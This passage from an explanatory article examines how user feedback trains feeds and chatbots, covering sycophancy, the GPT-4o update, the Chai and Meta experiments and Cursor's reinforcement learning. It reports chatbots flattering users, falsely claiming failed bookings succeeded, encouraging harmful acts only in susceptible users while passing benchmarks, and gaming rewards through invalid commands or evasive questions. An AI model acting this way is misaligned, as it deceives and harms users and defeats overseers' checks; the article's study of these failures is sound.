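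The automated accounts were also far more persistent than people, objecting to every video on the topic and having no other interests. Kaplan and colleagues note that many users say the button does nothing, and that this can be consistent with a statistically clear reduction, which may still be smaller than they expected. Users may not even find the button, which TikTok puts in the share menu or behind a long press.

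Meta has recently made its controls more visible and more detailed. In October 2025, it began testing a feature called "Your Algorithm" on Instagram's Reels, and it extended the feature to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). The feature shows people a list of topics Instagram has inferred they like and lets them change it. In October 2026, Facebook began letting people add or remove interests by typing a request to a chatbot (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). These requests apply to both the main feed and Reels (MediaPost, 2026, *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization*).

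In a written request, people can express preferences that they can't express with a click, such as wanting less football until the season starts. They can also say what they want on reflection, before a session begins. But Instagram's list starts from what people have already watched, so their behaviour still shapes the choices they see. The effect of a request may also fade. Meta's older "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons on Reels changed the ranking scores of a video and others like it only temporarily, according to a company statement quoted by Social Media Today.

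Meta could test whether the new controls improve satisfaction by offering them to a random group of users and, some months later, surveying everyone in that group and in a control group. Comparing people who use the controls with people who don't would be misleading, because those who write instructions probably differ from the rest and may have been unhappier with their feeds to begin with.

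## What happens when chatbots are trained on user feedback?

A company can use feedback to train a chatbot much as it would to rank a feed. It logs how people respond to the chatbot's replies and trains a reward model, a program that scores a reply by predicting how people will respond to it. It then adjusts the chatbot to write replies that score higher, a process called reinforcement learning. Companies often add several scores together, such as predicted approval, helpfulness and safety, so someone has to choose how much weight each one gets, as in X's value model.

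The main difference is that a feed chooses among items that other people have made, while a chatbot writes its own. A chatbot can therefore produce flattery on any subject and tailor it to what a person has just revealed about themselves. When Facebook changed its ranking weights, publishers had to notice which posts did well and change what they wrote, whereas training directly changes what a chatbot writes.

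The best-known result is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them when they are wrong. Suppose one in five of a chatbot's draft replies is flattering, and the reward model always scores flattering drafts slightly above honest ones. If the company shows users the highest-scoring of four drafts, 59% of the replies they see will be flattering. With 16 drafts, 97% will be. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among those with the highest rewards. This is a form of selection error in which the errors all favour the same kind of reply.

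### What the signals can miss

| Signal | What it suggests | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or heart | The person liked the reply | Flattery, or a warm goodbye |
| Thumbs down | The reply was wrong or unhelpful | An unwelcome truth, or a justified refusal |
| Longer conversation | The person was interested | The chatbot had not yet solved the problem |
| Return visit | The chatbot was useful | Habit or emotional attachment |
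| Regenerated reply or rephrased question | The reply missed the point | Curiosity, or a change of mind |
| Accepted code | The suggestion was right | The developer had not tested it yet |

A thumbs up is explicit feedback, but it is still a proxy for whether the reply helped the user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when the chatbot had actually distorted someone's beliefs, but well below average when it had distorted their values or actions. This may be because people can regret acting on a chatbot's advice, but have no reason to complain about a false belief they still hold.

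Other signals can mislead in the same way. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot rated its replies more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. Some of them may have been right not to apologise, but the sycophantic chatbot also mentioned the other person's perspective less often. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that chatbots designed to seek a relationship made people more attached to them, even as the quality of the relationship declined over time. A company that counted return visits could mistake that attachment for satisfaction.

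Chatbot companies could also record something like dwell time. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read replies to 1,336 questions. When this data was added, a reward model's accuracy at predicting which replies people preferred rose from 55% to 64%. Gaze tracking needs access to the user's webcam, which few people would allow in ordinary use.

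### Choosing replies that keep people talking

An early experiment on Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters and artificial friends, shows how much the choice of signal matters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), the chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a reward model picked the one to send. The researchers did not retrain the chatbot itself, which was a small model by current standards.

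The researchers trained three reward models on labels taken from users' behaviour. One predicted whether the user would send another message, another whether the user would keep the reply instead of asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. The researchers then assigned new users to the chatbot with one of these reward models or to the same chatbot without one, and compared the groups over 30 days.

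| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Selecting for continuation lengthened conversations more than six times as much as selecting against regeneration did, but raised retention only half as much. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so this difference in retention is fairly clear, but the difference between the second and third rows could be due to chance.

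One possible reason is that the continuation label marks the last reply in every conversation as a failure, even if it was a friendly goodbye or solved the person's problem, while a request for a new version is a complaint about one particular reply. Avoiding bad replies also seemed to matter more than finding excellent ones. Selecting replies likely to get at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while selecting for four stars had no clear effect.

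Conversation length also depends on things unrelated to the replies' content. When Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. Long conversations don't necessarily lead to frequent use, either. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo, found that the people with the longest conversations came back for fewer sessions. That is only a correlation, but it agrees with the Chai results. Neither team asked people whether they were glad they had spent the time.

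### Training on hearts

Meta tried a signal with nearly the opposite bias. Users of its Meta AI assistant can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a reward model to predict these hearts and adding it to Meta's existing scores for helpfulness and safety. The researchers compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts.

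| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the A/B test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Training on hearts can therefore reward goodbyes that users didn't ask for. When hearts had the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still writing to it. Training on whether users continue the conversation instead penalises replies that end it well.

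These goodbyes probably produced few of the extra hearts. One reply in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28% rise is 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The chatbot said "bye" in about 2,100 more replies per 100,000. If each goodbye raised the chance of a heart by 0.1 percentage points, they would account for only about 2 of the 28. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and most of it probably came from the more cheerful tone.

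Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But cheerful people may both give more hearts and enjoy chatbots more, so this doesn't show that extra hearts make people stay. The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. The drop in helpfulness is only a prediction by a model trained on paid annotators' judgments, but it is large enough to suggest that when a company optimises heavily for hearts, replies earn more of them while becoming less useful.

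A second Meta team used reactions more cautiously in its chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which play characters that users create. To train them, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, relied mainly on trained annotators' judgments of which reply was more engaging. They used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation only to help select training examples, because they found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering.

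Seven of the eight versions released after the launch raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The exception was version 12, which reduced use per active user by 2.9% and used far more emojis. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest rate so far, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that training has exploited errors in the reward model. This check is useful against one kind of Goodhart failure, but it protects engagement, and the team did not test whether engagement tracked satisfaction.

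### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI thinks this signal is often useful, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy, and that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It is therefore unclear from this case how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings.

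The results of OpenAI's automated tests before the launch generally looked good, but none of the tests it required for a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the update's replies and were also more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the model was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure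 at the company, according to the report.

If this reporting is right, adding a second metric gave little protection because it had the same weakness as the first. Thumbs-up ratings and return visits can both rise when most people mildly enjoy flattery, even if others find it insulting or are harmed by it. A short test may also end before people notice that the chatbot praises everything. Complaints after the launch revealed the problem when the metrics had not, although the people who complained in public were not a random sample of users either.

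OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was also among those that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give expert testers' impressions more weight, and let volunteers try some models early. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's personality or honesty even when A/B tests looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but did not explain how it would measure that.

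Return visits remained a target. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an October 2025 memo to OpenAI staff set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson told them that the company looks at whether people return because it shows that they find ChatGPT useful. People often do return for that reason, but the April update shows that they can also return for flattery.

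### Manipulating only the people it works on

A company might hope to notice such behaviour because it would affect everyone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training could instead produce a chatbot that manipulates only a few people. They started with small, safety-trained models and had other language models play the users and give thumbs up or down. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot towards replies with high approval and away from those with low approval.

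In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to react badly when told about it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The chatbot learned to give this encouragement within a few rounds of training.

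The researchers then changed the therapy users so that only 2% still rewarded harmful encouragement. The background descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. A chatbot that encouraged everyone would have lost approval from the other 98%. Training instead produced a model that gave harmful encouragement to the susceptible users and appropriate advice to the rest. The same thing happened when the susceptible users were not described as gullible, as long as something else in their descriptions set them apart.

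A feed has a similar incentive to shift its users' preferences, but it can do so only by choosing among the items available. Targeting susceptible users also makes the behaviour hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy model did no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tested two remedies, and neither worked reliably. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but the therapy model's harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. Its benchmark scores improved, however, so it looked safer than it was. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead steered people away from booking, a subtler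 deception that the filter often failed to flag as harmful.

The experiments show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it does so in real products. The simulated users approved of harmful replies more consistently than real people would, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They got similar results with larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. The finding about the 2% matters most for real products, because the behaviour requires only that a few users reward harmful replies and that the chatbot can recognise those users.

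### Learning from what people write next

Chatbot users can also explain what was wrong. A message such as "I asked for the Friday timetable, not Saturday's" gives the system far more information than a thumbs down. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how useful such messages are by having language models revise faulty replies with and without the user's feedback. They then used an automated check to assess whether each revision had fixed the problem.

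| Replies revised | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults added by the researchers | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Faults added by the researchers | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% |

The figures for added faults are more reliable because the researchers knew the right answer and the automated check agreed closely with human reviewers. On the real conversations, the check agreed with reviewers only slightly more than expected by chance. The researchers also kept only feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, about half of the total. The rest was personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan.

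An AI judge often missed the improvement. In real conversations where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The check for whether a revision had fixed the problem was weak on real conversations, so the judge may sometimes have been right. But even when the researchers had introduced the faults themselves, the judge preferred the large model's corrected reply only 54.6% of the time. A company that relies on AI judges could therefore conclude that user feedback is useless when it is helping.

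These revisions improved individual replies without changing the model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used follow-up messages for training. Their method calculates how likely the model was to write each token (a word or part of a word) of its reply, then recalculates this with the user's next message included. The training signal for each token is

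signal = log(probability with the follow-up ÷ probability without it)

Suppose someone asks for a yes-or-no answer, the model adds an explanation, and the person complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the explanation's first word from 0.8 to 0.2, the signal for that word is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, and training makes the model less likely to write it. The probability of "yes" doesn't change, so training doesn't push the model away from that word. A thumbs down would have counted against the whole reply, including the "yes".

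Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. All four improved on a test of general reply quality and on one of following instructions. On the reply-quality test, one model's score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% and another's from 37.9% to 46.1%, although the second model got slightly worse at hard maths and coding problems. An AI judge scores the reply-quality test, so it may have the blind spot that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found.

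The method also depends on users being right. If a user wrongly rejects a correct answer, and the model changes its answer when given that objection, training will teach it to give the wrong answer from the start. Corrections carry more information than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but training on them still rewards the model for agreeing with users.

### Training on accepted code

Programming tools have an advantage over conversational chatbots, because a developer who accepts a bad suggestion usually has to deal with the consequences. Cursor, a code editor, predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains the model on these decisions. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected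 one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Unlike a feed, which has to fill the screen, it can show nothing. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

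Whether a developer accepts a code suggestion depends on more than its quality. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that personal coding habits, the project and the immediate context also affect acceptance. A tool that maximised its acceptance rate might therefore show more suggestions to people who accept almost anything, and those people may be the least likely to catch a mistake.

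Cursor also uses delayed evidence to train its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a system that turns users' responses into rewards and can release a retrained model every five hours. In an A/B test, the new model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The model was also 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the improvement, since Chai's users responded to speed alone.

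Composer's training had a version of the missing-negatives problem. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as negative. Later, the agent began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward again.

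Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code soon notice when they don't get it. The researchers expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks and users judge finished work instead of single edits. Even then, a developer may approve a change with a security flaw that nobody finds for months, and the approval will be logged as a success.
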